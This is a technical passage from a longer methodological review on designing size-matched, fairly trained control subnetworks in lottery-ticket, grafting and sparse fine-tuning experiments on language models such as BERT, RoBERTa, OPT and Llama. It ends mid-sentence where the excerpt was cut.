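In studies of reinforcement learning, the pruned-away weights can be more or less numerous than the kept ones. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training changes about 5% to 30% of a model's weights, so there are between 2.3 and 19 unchanged weights for each changed one. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) compares training on a chosen set of weights with training on its complement, and also includes a random mask covering 74.02% of the weights. Any two masks of that size share at least about 65% of their weights, so even a control chosen for the least overlap would contain most of the mask it was testing.

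A control may also need to borrow weights from the ticket in a single layer, even when the ticket is tiny overall. In the three-layer example from the previous section, the ticket kept 1% of all weights but 80% of the first layer. A pruned-away control that matches the ticket's density in every layer needs 1,600 of that layer's 2,000 weights, but pruning removed only 400. The other 1,200 have to come from the ticket, and they make up 12% of the control. Inverting the mask without matching densities would instead give the control 20% of the first layer and 99.5% of the last, making the first layer sparse and the last dense, the reverse of the ticket.

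### When the leftover is too small

When pruning removed fewer components than the ticket contained, Prasanna and colleagues sampled from the removed components, then added a random sample of the remaining ones until the "bad" subnetwork was as large as the ticket. Anna Rogers, one of the three researchers, describes this addition as "a few elements" in an online essay about the work. Judging by the paper's component counts, it was usually much larger.

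On MNLI, the structured ticket kept an average of 95 heads and 8.4 MLP blocks over five runs, which comes to 58.3 million weights. The paper gives its density as 55%. That figure fits a count over the whole model of 110 million weights, embeddings included. The controls, however, choose only among heads and blocks, which hold 85 million weights, and within that pool the ticket's density is 69%. A control with as many weights must take at least 54% of them from the ticket. The same calculation for three other tasks gives this picture (SST-2 is about the sentiment of film reviews, and CoLA about whether a sentence is grammatical):

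| Task | Heads in the ticket | MLP blocks in the ticket | Reported density | Density within the pool | Ticket weights in an equal-sized "bad" control, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 67.0 | 7.8 | 47% | 59% | 30% |
| QQP | 78.2 | 8.6 | 53% | 66% | 48% |
| MNLI | 95.0 | 8.4 | 55% | 69% | 54% |
| CoLA | 92.2 | 10.8 | 65% | 81% | 77% |

On CoLA, a random control would contain 81% of the ticket on average, so the "bad" and random subnetworks are nearly the same kind of control. On SST-2, the ticket makes up well over half of the pool, although the reported densities are below one half, which would suggest that no borrowing was needed.

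Magnitude pruning gave a much cleaner comparison. On QNLI, a test of whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, about 53% of the weights in the heads and blocks survived. A control of equal size therefore has to borrow only about 11% of its weights from the ticket, compared with 54% for the structured ticket on the same task. The structured "bad" subnetworks retrained to better scores than the magnitude-pruned ones on most tasks, and the borrowed components could account for part of that difference.

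Topping up the control with some of the ticket's own components biases the comparison in the control's favour. If the control still fails, the result is convincing, but if it succeeds, the borrowed components may be the reason. A simple check would be to retrain only the borrowed components, which on MNLI make up about 37% of the pool. If they scored as well as the whole control, the discarded components would have added nothing.

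Borrowing the ticket's lowest-ranked weights, instead of a random sample of them, reduces the bias without changing the amount of overlap. The control then consists of the lowest-ranked $sN$ weights in the pool. This has limited benefit for structured pruning. Prasanna and colleagues found that most of BERT's heads had similarly low importance scores, so ranking them gives little information about which are weakest.

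Another option is to leave the sizes unequal and retrain only what pruning removed. An earlier version of Prasanna and colleagues' paper included this plain inversion alongside the topped-up control. The inverted subnetworks contained no high-scoring components and performed worse, but Prasanna and colleagues acknowledged that their smaller size could be the reason. On CoLA, the inversion leaves about 52 heads and one or two blocks, with less than a quarter as many weights as the ticket, so its worse performance is weak evidence about which components were better.

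Shrinking the ticket to 50% density leaves enough pruned-away weights for a control of the same size, without any borrowing. It also changes the claim, since the smaller ticket may no longer match the full model, and it strengthens the leftover. If a ticket shrinks from 70% of the pool to 50%, the weights it gives up make up 40% of the new leftover and are the best weights in it. A good score for that leftover is fair evidence against the smaller ticket, but as evidence against the original ticket it has the same weakness as a topped-up control, because the leftover includes some of the original ticket's weights.

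### When the leftover is too large

When a ticket is sparse, keeping all the leftover weights tests whether the ticket is necessary. If the model learns the task with the other 99% of its weights, it does not need the ticket's 1%. But the ticket's weights could still be far more useful, weight for weight, than any others, so this result does not show that the choice of the 1% made no difference.

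Randomly sampling the leftover weights down to the ticket's size does test the choice of weights. The control contains none of the ticket's weights, so overlap cannot explain a good score. It is a gentler test than the name "bad subnetwork" suggests, because the leftover now makes up most of the network's weights. If a ticket holds the top-ranked 30% of the weights, its average weight is at the 85th percentile of the ranking, compared with the 50th for a random control and the 35th for a sample from the leftover. At 1% density, the average for the leftover sample rises to the 49.5th percentile, so it seems to add little, if anything, to a random control.

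Taking the lowest-ranked weights restores the contrast. At 30% density, the average weight in such a control is at the 15th percentile. Zhou and colleagues used this design in their opposing pairs. They ranked the weights within each layer and kept the same share of a given layer under both rules, so neither side of a pair benefited from a better division of weights among the layers. If the ranking instead covers the whole network, the lowest-ranked weights may come mostly from a few large layers, leaving the control with almost no weights in others.

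Using only the lowest-ranked weights biases the comparison against the control. The smallest weights suffer most from weak signals, and the worst 30% of a ranking may include weights that are actively harmful. The control is therefore expected to fail, and its failure would show only that the ranking has some merit. A match with the ticket would be remarkable. Both this control and one sampled from the pruned-away weights are easy to build, and if both match the ticket, it is very hard to argue that the ticket's weights were the ones that mattered.

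### Which way a mismatch misleads

More weights usually give a subnetwork more capacity to learn. A control that is too small therefore tends to make the ticket look special, and one that is too large tends to make it look ordinary. Whether an unequal comparison is still informative depends on the result:

| | Control scores clearly lower | Control scores as high as the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Control is smaller | Ambiguous: size or choice of weights | Strong evidence against the ticket's advantage |
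| Control is larger | Strong evidence for the ticket's advantage | Ambiguous: size or choice of weights |

Suppose a ticket keeps 70% of the weights and its plain inversion, which keeps the other 30%, scores just as well after retraining. Researchers don't need to add weights to this control. It matched the ticket with less than half as many weights and none of the ticket's own, so adding more would probably only strengthen the case against the ticket. Resizing is also unnecessary when a ticket with 10% of the weights beats the other 90%, because a smaller sample of that 90% would probably lose too.

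This argument needs the word "usually" because scores do not always rise with size. Zhou and colleagues note that image networks with 50% to 90% of their weights pruned often beat the unpruned network. Frankle and Carbin found that a LeNet ticket at 51.3% density learned faster than the full network but more slowly than a ticket at 21.1%. In such a range, a larger control might score lower than the ticket because of its extra weights. In that case, the two "strong evidence" entries in the table need support from a second control of a different size.

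### Comparing whole curves

The most informative remedy is to plot score against density for every kind of subnetwork rather than compare them at a single size. Zhou and colleagues did this for eight selection rules and random masks, averaging five runs at each pruning rate. Chen and colleagues plotted such curves for magnitude-pruned and random subnetworks of BERT on three tasks, but not for pruned-away controls.

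Reading such a plot vertically compares the scores of subnetworks of the same size, while reading it horizontally shows how many more weights a control needs to match the ticket's score. For example, if a ticket at 30% density scored 82 and samples from its leftover weights first reached 82 at 54% density, the control would need 1.8 times as many weights as the ticket. This ratio is easier to interpret than a gap in points, which can look small just because the task is easy or the scores are near their ceiling.

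There are two natural ways to draw the curve for a pruned-away control, so the rule needs to be clear. The first fixes the ticket and takes larger and larger samples of its leftover weights, so the curve stops at density $1-s$, where those weights run out. The second keeps the lowest-ranked weights at every density, so the curve continues to the full model. Beyond density $1-s$, however, the second method's subnetworks contain some of the ticket's weights, which may cause a late rise in the curve. Marking $1-s$ on the plot would prevent readers from misreading such a rise.

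The drawback is that five densities, four kinds of subnetwork and five runs of each require 100 rounds of retraining per task. This is feasible for BERT but may not be for reinforcement learning on a large model. In that case, testing only two well-chosen densities would still help, including 50%, where the pruned-away control is cleanest.

### Small subnetworks of "super-survivors"

Prasanna and colleagues also designed a comparison that avoids most of the borrowing. For each task, they ran structured pruning five times with different random starts for the output layer, and kept only the heads and blocks that survived all five runs. These "super-survivors" formed a much smaller subnetwork, with 10% to 28% of the model's weights on most tasks. The researchers built a "bad" subnetwork of the same size from the components least likely to survive, and a random subnetwork from components in neither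 of the other two.

That last set is random only within the middle of the ranking, since it excludes both the best and the worst components, so it does not represent the whole model. Its advantage is that a good score cannot come from overlap with the super-survivors, because it contains none of them. Counting survivals over five runs should also give a steadier ranking than a single run's importance scores, many of which were nearly tied.

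The three sets can be separate only if each takes up no more than a third of the pool. On MNLI, the super-survivors were 40 heads and four MLP blocks, so three separate sets just fit, using 120 of the 144 heads and all twelve blocks. On QNLI, five blocks survived, and three separate sets would need fifteen. On CoLA, nine blocks survived, so the sets would have to overlap heavily, which defeats the purpose of the design on that task.

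The super-survivors also differ from the original tickets. Each of the five tickets kept 90% of the full model's performance after pruning, but nobody selected their common core to work as a unit. Two heads that can replace each other might survive in different runs, and then neither would be in the core. The design therefore tests whether the most consistently selected components are special. A negative result would leave open whether a complete ticket is special.

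### Fixing the sparsity before comparing tasks

Unequal sizes cause the same problem when comparing tickets from different tasks. Chen and colleagues asked whether a ticket found on one task also works on another. Their tickets ranged from 10% density on QQP to 60% on SQuAD, so a SQuAD ticket might do well on QQP simply because it has six times as many weights as QQP's own ticket. They named this as a confounding factor.

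Their remedy was to prune every task's subnetwork to 70% sparsity, or 30% density, before training it on the other tasks. The price was that six of the eleven subnetworks became too sparse to count as winning tickets even on the task they came from. If one of these then fell short of the full model on a new task, the cause could be its small size and not a poor fit between the tasks. Chen and colleagues therefore added a second yardstick. Write $T(A,B)$ for the score on task $B$ of the subnetwork found on task $A$. They calculated

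$$
T(A,B)-T(B,B),
$$

which compares the transferred subnetwork with an equally sparse one found on the target task itself. Both have lost the same number of weights, so the difference should come from which ones they kept.

Any single sparsity is somewhat arbitrary, and Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment at 50%, where only the SQuAD subnetwork was too sparse to be a winning ticket on its own task. They also ran a version in which each ticket kept its own size, which reintroduces the confounding factor but shows how actual winning tickets transfer. For the subnetwork found by continuing BERT's pre-training task of predicting blanked-out words, they pruned it anew to the size of each target task's ticket. This matches the sizes in every pair exactly without forcing all the tasks to one density.

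## Deciding what happens to the weights outside the subnetwork

Even when a ticket and its control are the same size in every layer, the comparison depends on what happens to the weights outside the mask. Researchers can set them to zero or leave them in the model at their pre-trained values. Papers use the terms "winning ticket" and "random subnetwork" in both cases, although the experiments address different questions.

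### Four treatments

$\theta_0$ denotes the pre-trained weights, and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ denotes the weights after ordinary fine-tuning. In the twelve-weight matrix from the first section, the top row after fine-tuning was (0.8, −0.1, 0.3, −0.6), and the mask kept the two outer weights. Suppose the same row was (0.78, −0.11, 0.31, −0.57) before fine-tuning.

| Treatment | Weights in the model | Top row | Question |
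|---|---|---|---|
| Zero and test | $m\odot\theta_{\text{ft}}$ | 0.8, 0, 0, −0.6 | What can this part already do alone? |
| Zero and retrain | $m\odot\theta_0$, then training inside the mask | Starts at 0.78, 0, 0, −0.57 | What can this part learn alone? |
| Freeze and train | $\theta_0$, then training inside the mask | Starts at 0.78, −0.11, 0.31, −0.57 | Is changing these weights enough to learn the task? |
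| Graft | $\theta_0+m\odot(\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_0)$ | 0.8, −0.11, 0.31, −0.6 | Which changes from fine-tuning carry the skill? |

Most lottery ticket work on BERT sets the weights outside the subnetwork to zero and retrains the ones inside. Another approach freezes the outside weights and trains the rest, so the mask only selects which weights to update. This doesn't produce a smaller network, because the model still needs all its weights to run. Grafting skips retraining and examines the changes that fine-tuning made.

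Testing a network immediately after zeroing the weights outside the subnetwork avoids retraining, but the results are easy to over-read. A low score may mean only that removing those weights disrupted signals the skill depends on. A high score can also mislead if the researchers used the task's data to find the mask. Zhou and colleagues found masks that raised image networks with random weights to 86% accuracy on handwritten digits and 41% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives about 10%. Those networks had no learned skill for a mask to uncover, so choosing the mask was itself a kind of training.

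Grafting also changes what the pruned-away control tests. The control keeps the fine-tuned weights outside the ticket and resets the ticket's weights to their pre-trained values, so it tests whether the model needed the changes fine-tuning made to the ticket.

### Why the same random mask can be a weak or a strong rival

Take one unit that adds up its weighted inputs. Let its output be $h_0$ before fine-tuning and $h_0+\Delta h$ afterwards, for the same inputs. With a random mask of density $s$, its average output is

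$$
\text{zeroed: } s\,(h_0+\Delta h),\qquad
\text{frozen, before training: } h_0,\qquad
\text{grafted: } h_0+s\,\Delta h .
$$

If the weights outside the subnetwork are set to zero at 1% density, a unit with 768 inputs keeps about eight of them. Its output shrinks to a hundredth on average and depends heavily on which eight are kept, and this output feeds into the next layer. Retraining would have to rebuild a language model from the remaining weights, using only a small dataset for one task.

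If the researchers freeze the other 99% of the weights instead, the unit's initial output is exactly $h_0$ whichever mask they drew. The random control is then much harder to outperform, because it starts as a complete language model and only has to learn to apply its existing abilities to the task. A random graft is also a working model, but it receives on average only 1% of the fine-tuning change, so it should behave almost like the pre-trained model.

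*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the choice between setting weights to zero and returning them to their pretrained values can matter. WizardMath-13B, a 13-billion-weight model fine-tuned for mathematics, solved 64.2% of the school problems in the GSM8K test, but only 0.4% after the team set a random 10% of its weights to zero. Fine-tuned models usually performed about as well as before when the team instead undid a random 90% of the changes from fine-tuning and multiplied the remaining changes by ten.

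A rough calculation suggests why. Removing a random share $p$ of a set of numbers and multiplying the rest by $1/(1-p)$ preserves their average contribution but adds noise with variance proportional to $p/(1-p)$ times their squared size. Since $p/(1-p)$ is 9 when $p$ is 90% and 1/9 when $p$ is 10%, removing 10% of the weights adds more noise than removing 90% of the changes from fine-tuning whenever the weights are more than nine times as large as the changes. Yu and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually changed weights by less than 0.002.

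Densities are not comparable between tickets that set the weights outside the mask to zero and tickets that freeze them. Chen and colleagues' BERT tickets, with zeros outside the mask, needed 10% to 60% of the weights, depending on the task. A ticket at 0.05% density with frozen weights outside the mask still uses the other 99.95%, so it is not hundreds of times more efficient.

### Zeroing and retraining: which masks preserve pre-training

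Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Win Lottery Tickets in BERT Transfer via Task-agnostic Mask Training*, tested the idea that a good mask does little damage to what the model learned in pre-training. (This is a different group from the Liu and colleagues who retrained slimmed image networks in 2018.) They compared random masks, two kinds of magnitude pruning and masks that they trained.

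1. Freeze the pre-trained weights and give each one a score, starting with high scores for the weights that magnitude pruning would keep.
2. Set every weight with a score below a threshold to zero.
3. Measure how badly the remaining network predicts blanked-out words in Wikipedia articles.
4. Adjust the scores, but not the weights, to reduce that error, and move the threshold to hold the density constant.

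A second version trained the mask to make the network's internal representations resemble those of the full BERT. In both versions, the team then fine-tuned the subnetwork on each task, with the weights outside the mask set to zero. For each method except one-shot magnitude pruning, which produces only one mask, they made three masks and fine-tuned each three times.

At 50% density, every kind of BERT subnetwork except the random ones kept at least 90% of the full model's average score. The same was true of RoBERTa at 70% density. As the masks got smaller, trained masks did better than iterative magnitude pruning, which did better than one-shot magnitude pruning. At 10% density, all the methods scored about half of the full model's average.

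Liu and colleagues also measured each subnetwork's error on blanked-out words before fine-tuning. Subnetworks with lower error generally scored higher on the tasks after fine-tuning. At 50% density, the random subnetworks did much worse on both measures. Layer densities can't explain this, because the magnitude method ranked weights within each matrix and so gave every matrix the same density, roughly as a uniform random draw does. Training masks to reduce the error on blanked-out words also raised task scores.

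Liu and colleagues acknowledge gaps in this explanation. Among the selected masks at 50% density, lower pre-training error brought little or no improvement on the tasks. Between 40% and 20% density, one-shot magnitude masks predicted blanked-out words worse than random masks but scored better after fine-tuning. Preserving pre-training seems to account for much of the advantage over random masks, but not all of it.

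They also suggest that BERT may contain several separate regions of winning tickets, because different methods found different masks. The overlap between these masks seems to me weak support for this, since it is far above chance.

At 20% density, iterative magnitude pruning and mask training on blanked-out words had roughly 70% to 75% of their kept weights in common, whereas two random masks would share 20%. Mask training also produced clearly worse subnetworks when it started from a random mask instead of a magnitude-pruned one.

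### Freezing and training: the "dominant" ticket

In *Finding the Dominant Winning Ticket in Pre-Trained Language Models*, Gong, He and colleagues (2022) reported a far smaller ticket in RoBERTa-large. They first fine-tuned the model with a penalty for moving weights away from their pre-trained values, so most weights hardly changed. The few that did were clustered in particular rows or columns of each matrix. They selected at most one or at most three of these lines per matrix, reset the model to its pre-trained weights, and trained only the selected lines. For the random control, they chose the same number of lines at random.

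These are averages of five runs. RTE, like MNLI, tests whether one text follows from another, but it has only about 2,500 training examples.

| Weights trained | QNLI | MNLI | CoLA | RTE | Mean of all eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.7 | 90.4 | 68.0 | 86.4 | 88.9 |
| Ticket, 0.19% | 94.3 | 90.5 | 69.0 | 86.6 | 88.9 |
| Random, 0.19% | 94.1 | 89.8 | 68.6 | 72.2 | 86.7 |
| Ticket, 0.05% | 94.6 | 90.4 | 69.7 | 87.7 | 89.1 |
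| Random, 0.05% | 91.7 | 85.4 | 51.4 | 68.5 | 80.4 |
| Bias terms only, 0.06% | 94.5 | 86.7 | 66.3 | 86.3 | 87.6 |

At 0.05% density, the ticket beats the random control by almost nine points on average. At 0.19%, most of the difference comes from RTE, and the average gap on the other seven tasks is less than half a point. Gong and colleagues also trained a random 5% of the individual weights in each matrix, and the resulting models came within 0.3 points of full fine-tuning or beat it on all eight tasks. They conclude that winning tickets become rarer as they get smaller. Adewuyi and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They used random 1% masks in reinforcement learning and also froze the other weights.

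The control is good because it matches how the ticket is divided among matrices and arranged in whole lines, but it differs in how often it includes bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its sums. Gong and colleagues treated each matrix's biases as one more line that could be selected. In the matrix that combines the outputs of the attention heads, the biases ranked among the top three lines in 15 of the 24 layers, while a random draw of one line would pick them about one time in a thousand. Training only the biases works much better than training random lines of about the same total size, so the biases may account for some of the ticket's advantage. A control that kept the ticket's biases and randomised its other lines would test this.

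The ticket was also stable. On average, tickets from different random starts or different tasks had more than two thirds of their combined weights in common. But this doesn't show that the ticket is unique, since one method can keep finding the same good mask even when many other good masks exist.

### Grafting: which changes carry the skill

Panigrahi and colleagues looked for the changes that mattered in a RoBERTa model that had already been fine-tuned. They began with the weights that had moved most, then spent 100 steps adjusting the mask to reduce the grafted model's error on the task. Their controls were grafts of random weights, of the weights that moved most, and of a "FISH" mask, which contains the weights that most affect the pre-trained model's predictions according to a measure called Fisher information. The learned regions did much better than the most-moved weights at low densities.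 For the others, the scores were as follows (AG News is a test of sorting news by topic):

| Grafted changes | SST-2 | AG News | QNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92.3 | 92.7 | 88.0 | 79.6 |
| Learned region, 0.01% | 92.4 | 91.1 | 84.7 | 76.3 |
| FISH mask, 0.01% | 90.8 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 57.0 |
| Random, 0.01% | 77.8 | 65.8 | 50.7 | 51.6 |
| Random, 1% | 78.7 | 67.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |

A random graft's 77.8% on SST-2 might look like most of the skill. But a random graft a hundred times larger scores only 0.9 points more, so nearly all of that 77.8% probably comes from the pre-trained model, which can already judge many film reviews when given a suitable prompt. In later experiments, Panigrahi and colleagues corrected for this by calculating a relative gain,

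$$
\frac{P_{\text{graft}}-P_{\text{pre-trained}}}{P_{\text{fine-tuned}}-P_{\text{pre-trained}}},
$$

where $P$ is the score. If the smaller random graft stands in for the pre-trained model, the FISH mask recovers about 90% of the gain on SST-2 but only 39% on QNLI.

The learned region had two advantages over the random grafts besides its choice of weights. First, it was found through 100 steps of optimisation on the task. Running the same search on a model whose fine-tuning changes had been shuffled would show how much skill the search can produce by itself. Second, many of the learned region's weights were in the normalisation layers, which rescale signals and hold only about 37,000 of the model's 85 million trainable weights. A uniform random mask of 8,500 weights would include about four weights from these layers. A random graft with the same number of weights in each layer as the learned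 region would be a fairer control.

None of these controls is built from the weights outside the subnetwork. The closest substitute comes from an experiment in which the team trained one model on eight tasks together, found a region for each task, and grafted each region alone. Each region mostly helped its own task and a few similar ones, and the regions overlapped little. This is good evidence that the regions are specific to their tasks, since each region serves as a selected, optimised control for the others. It doesn't show whether the model would lose a skill without the region for that skill.

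Training a set of weights alone can give very different results from grafting them from a fully fine-tuned model. Training only RoBERTa's biases, with everything else frozen, reached 87.8% on QNLI, almost as good as full fine-tuning. But grafting the biases from a fully fine-tuned model did not transfer the skill well. Although a model can learn the task through its biases alone, ordinary fine-tuning evidently doesn't rely on them.

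Grafting and retraining also give different results for learned regions. On QNLI, the original graft scored 84.7%, and retraining the region with all other weights frozen raised the score to 87.4%. On SNLI, a related task that neither model was trained on, the graft scored 80.1% and the retrained model 66.4%, although both used the same mask.

The result also depends on how the model was originally fine-tuned. Sparse grafts worked after training with plain gradient descent. After single-task training with AdamW, a very common training algorithm, they worked only if the training included a penalty on the total change in the weights. So when a search fails to find a small region, the cause may be the training algorithm rather than the skill itself.

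### Random and leftover grafts in larger models

Yu and colleagues' results seem to contradict the poor scores of random grafts, especially since they also tested RoBERTa on QNLI and similar tasks. Much of the difference probably comes from rescaling. A plain random graft at 10% density produces a tenth of the change on average, $h_0+0.1\,\Delta h$, while multiplying the surviving changes by ten restores the average to $h_0+\Delta h$. Yu and colleagues also used higher densities than the random grafts did, usually 10% or more. At 1%, their method still worked for the 70-billion-weight WizardMath but failed for the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions.

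With this scaling, random selection usually beat keeping the largest changes, particularly at low densities. The team left the largest changes unscaled because scaling them cut the GSM8K score from 46.7% to 0.4% in 7-billion-weight models at 30% density. The largest changes already supply a disproportionate share of the total, so multiplying them by the same factor overshoots. A fair comparison has to use the scaling that works best for each kind of mask.

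*A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) disputes the explanation that random dropping works because it preserves each layer's average output. It argues that dropping changes at random is sufficient but not necessary, and that the edits only need to be random with respect to each change's effect on the model's error. Under either explanation, a good score for a scaled random graft is strong evidence against the claim that a skill depends on a few particular changes.

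"Pre-trained" also needs a precise meaning. WizardCoder-Python-13B descends from Code Llama, which is Llama 2 further trained on 500 billion tokens (pieces of text) of mostly code. When Yu and colleagues measured WizardCoder's changes from Llama 2, undoing 10% of them cut its score on a programming test from 63.4% to zero. These changes were much larger than its changes from Code Llama because they included all of Code Llama's extra training.

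In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) tested both a selected part of the fine-tuning changes and what was left over. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, on invented facts about which actors appeared together in films. They switched between pre-trained and fine-tuned weights from word to word as each model read a sentence. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last word before the answer recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned performance. Using them everywhere except those two places left accuracy near zero, about the same as the pre-trained model's. The changes were therefore both sufficient and necessary at those places. But this locates the skill in positions in a sentence, not in a small set of weights, because the models used all of their fine-tuned weights at the selected words.

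Grafts between models can also fail because they copy the wrong layers. In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied blocks of neighbouring layers from six reasoning-trained models into instruction-tuned models of the same design, with 3 to 14 billion weights. They chose the layers where reasoning training had most altered the relationships between the model's internal representations. These grafts raised accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems by 3.2 to 5.1 points on average, while grafts of the same number of layers from entirely different parts of the model lowered it.

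Models given the control grafts did worse than models with no graft, so the grafts must have damaged them. They still solved 82.2% of the problems they could solve before, against 91.9% for models given the selected layers. They also solved fewer new problems, 10.0% against 18.1%, though that could be partly due to the same damage. The comparison shows that the selected layers transfer better, but not necessarily that the other layers contain less of the skill.

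Lee and colleagues also exchanged six layers between a medical model and the general model it came from. Copying the medical layers into the general model raised its score on medical exam questions from 63.2% to 69.6%, about two thirds of the way to the medical model's 73.0%. Replacing the same layers in the medical model with the general model's did not lower its score, which was 73.8% afterwards. The six medical layers were therefore enough to transfer much of the skill, but they were not necessary for the medical model's performance.

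## Training, repeating and scoring the controls

A control can match the ticket in size and layer densities and still score worse for reasons unrelated to its mask. Perhaps the most common reason is the learning rate, because a rate that suits the ticket can leave a random subnetwork undertrained. Training noise and the choice of scoring rule can also decide the result.

### Random masks that matched LoRA

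Researchers long treated random masks as a weak baseline for fine-tuning part of a model. In *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, Xu and Zhang (2024) found that random masks do far better with a suitable learning rate. They compared the masks with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, a popular method that freezes the model and, for each chosen weight matrix, trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it.

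The main experiments used three OPT language models, with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion weights. The eleven tasks were the eight in SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, plus SST-2 and the question-answering tests SQuAD and DROP. For each task, Xu and Zhang sampled 1,000 training examples and 500 validation examples. Their masks picked weights from the query and value matrices of the attention layers, where they also applied LoRA, and all other weights stayed frozen. They tested nine densities and six learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.1 in tenfold steps, and averaged three runs. These are the mean scores over the eleven tasks:

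| Weights trained | OPT-125m | OPT-1.3b | OPT-13b | Best learning rate for OPT-13b on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.4 | 70.2 | 75.8 | 0.000001 |
| LoRA, 0.05% to 0.24% | 62.0 | 70.8 | 75.9 | 0.0001 |
| Random, 10% | 63.3 | 71.7 | 76.6 | 0.00001 |
| Random, 1% | 62.5 | 71.3 | 75.9 | 0.0001 |
| Random, 0.1% | 62.1 | 70.9 | 75.8 | 0.001 |
| Random, 0.01% | 60.6 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 0.01 |
| Random, 0.001% | 57.0 | 66.7 | 75.2 | 0.1 |

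At 0.1% density, random masks came within a tenth of a point of LoRA in all three models. At 0.001%, the largest model lost less than a point, but the smallest lost more than five. That density leaves about 130,000 trainable weights in the largest model and only about 1,250 in the smallest. The best learning rate (last column) rose tenfold each time the density fell tenfold.

The pattern also held in Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, although that model needed a finer search. At 0.001% density, it scored 95.5% on SST-2 with a learning rate of 0.05, compared with 94.7% for full fine-tuning. On RTE, it scored 83.0%, compared with 85.9% for full fine-tuning.

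Small differences in the table mean little. On CB, one of the SuperGLUE tasks, the 13-billion-weight model scored 89.3% at 10% density and 76.2% at 5%. That 13.1-point drop alone lowers the eleven-task average by 1.2 points.

The small training sets probably made the sparsest masks look better than they are. On MultiRC, a reading test, the 1.3-billion-weight model at 0.01% density beat full fine-tuning by 1.2 points with 1,000 training examples. With all 27,300 examples, it lost by 6.7 points at 0.01% density but by only 1.1 points at 0.1% density, where it still beat LoRA.

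### Why sparse masks need larger steps

Xu and Zhang's explanation is that a sparse mask makes the loss flatter and puts good solutions further away. A single output that adds up weighted inputs is enough to show why. Let the inputs be $x_i$, let the output be too high by $e$, and let the loss be $e^2/2$. With learning rate $\eta$, gradient descent changes each trainable weight by $-\eta e x_i$. For a random mask of density $s$, the output therefore changes by

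$$
-\eta e\sum_{i\in m}x_i^2\;\approx\;-\eta e\,s\sum_i x_i^2 .
$$

At 1% density, one training step corrects about a hundredth as much of the error as it would with all the weights, so equal progress takes a learning rate 100 times as high.

The sum over the mask is also the curvature of the loss, or how sharply the loss bends. If the learning rate exceeds two divided by the curvature, gradient descent overshoots the minimum by more with every step. The sparse mask has a hundredth of the curvature, so it can be trained with the larger steps it needs.

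The solutions are more distant because fewer weights have to produce the same change in the output. At 1% density, each trainable weight moves about 100 times as far, and the overall distance (the square root of the summed squared changes) grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{s}$, or ten, where $s$ is the density.

Xu and Zhang prove related results for linear regression with many more weights than examples. They also measured both effects in the OPT models, where sparser masks gave lower curvature and the weights ended further from their pre-trained values. When they kept the learning rate low and trained for longer, accuracy on SST-2 kept rising. The sparse models had therefore been undertrained, and their trainable weights could learn the task.

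The experiments used AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight, but this barely affects the argument. If every trainable weight moves by roughly $\eta$ per step, training a hundredth as many weights still moves the output about a hundredth as far.

### Each mask needs its own learning-rate search

The sum in that formula depends on which weights the mask contains as well as how many. A mask of weights with unusually large gradients has a larger sum than a random mask of the same density, so it needs smaller steps.

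Ilin, Zmushko and Richtárik (2026), in *Super-Tuning*, saw this difference when they fine-tuned Llama models with one and eight billion weights on arithmetic problems with worked answers. They tried eight learning rates for every mask and chose the rate with the lowest error on held-out data. After one pass through the training set, random masks did best at 0.001 and masks of the largest-gradient weights at 0.0001. Random masks then averaged 54.1% on six arithmetic tests in the smaller model, compared with 45.8% for the gradient masks, and 77.8% compared with 76.3% in the larger model. Training both at 0.0001 would have left the random control undertrained and could have reversed the result.

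Selection did help in another case. Masks of the smallest weights, which magnitude pruning would discard first, scored 59.3% and 79.0% after one pass. But each figure comes from a single training run, and the lead over random masks in the larger model is only 1.2 points.

Studies of LoRA show how much a shared learning rate can distort a comparison. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 used a fixed rate. (This is a different group from the Lee and colleagues who copied layers between models.) When they tuned ten methods separately, the best scores differed by only one or two points. One of the methods, PiSSA, starts LoRA's added matrices from the main directions of the pre-trained weights. In a one-billion-weight Gemma model trained on mathematics, PiSSA scored 13.7% and plain LoRA 9.1% at a learning rate of 0.00002.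 At 0.0011, PiSSA scored 15.5% and plain LoRA 19.8%. With the best rate for each, PiSSA scored 20.7% and plain LoRA 20.5%.

Repeating an unfair comparison only makes the wrong answer look more certain. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning for detecting unsafe prompts, using 15 runs of each at learning rates fixed in advance. Full fine-tuning scored 2.06 points higher, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.17 to 2.95. A search over learning rates then raised LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by 0.2, more than enough to close the gap.

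The comparison must also cover enough tasks. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (Rios, Dognin and colleagues, 2025) compared random masks with LoRA in Gemma and Mistral models of about 2 and 7 billion weights, training roughly as many weights with each method. On IMDB, a large set of film reviews, the two methods were never more than 0.3 points apart. But in the base Gemma model, which wasn't trained to follow instructions, training a random 0.037% of the weights did much worse than LoRA on other tasks, scoring 81.1% against 88.6% on MNLI and 57.8% against 69.0% on RTE.

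On those tasks, Rios and colleagues tried no learning rate above 0.001. Xu and Zhang's best rates were usually 0.001 at 0.05% density and 0.01 at 0.01%, so the best rate for Gemma could be just above the range Rios and colleagues tried. On RTE, the random mask did no better than training the output layer alone, which reached 60.3%, although the masked run trained that layer too. This looks more like a failure to train than a bad set of weights, but only a wider search could show which it was. Xu and Zhang's search may also have been too narrow for their sparsest masks, because the highest rate they tried was the best on nine of the eleven tasks for the largest OPT model at 0.001% density.

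Two other reports of selected weights beating random ones are hard to interpret:

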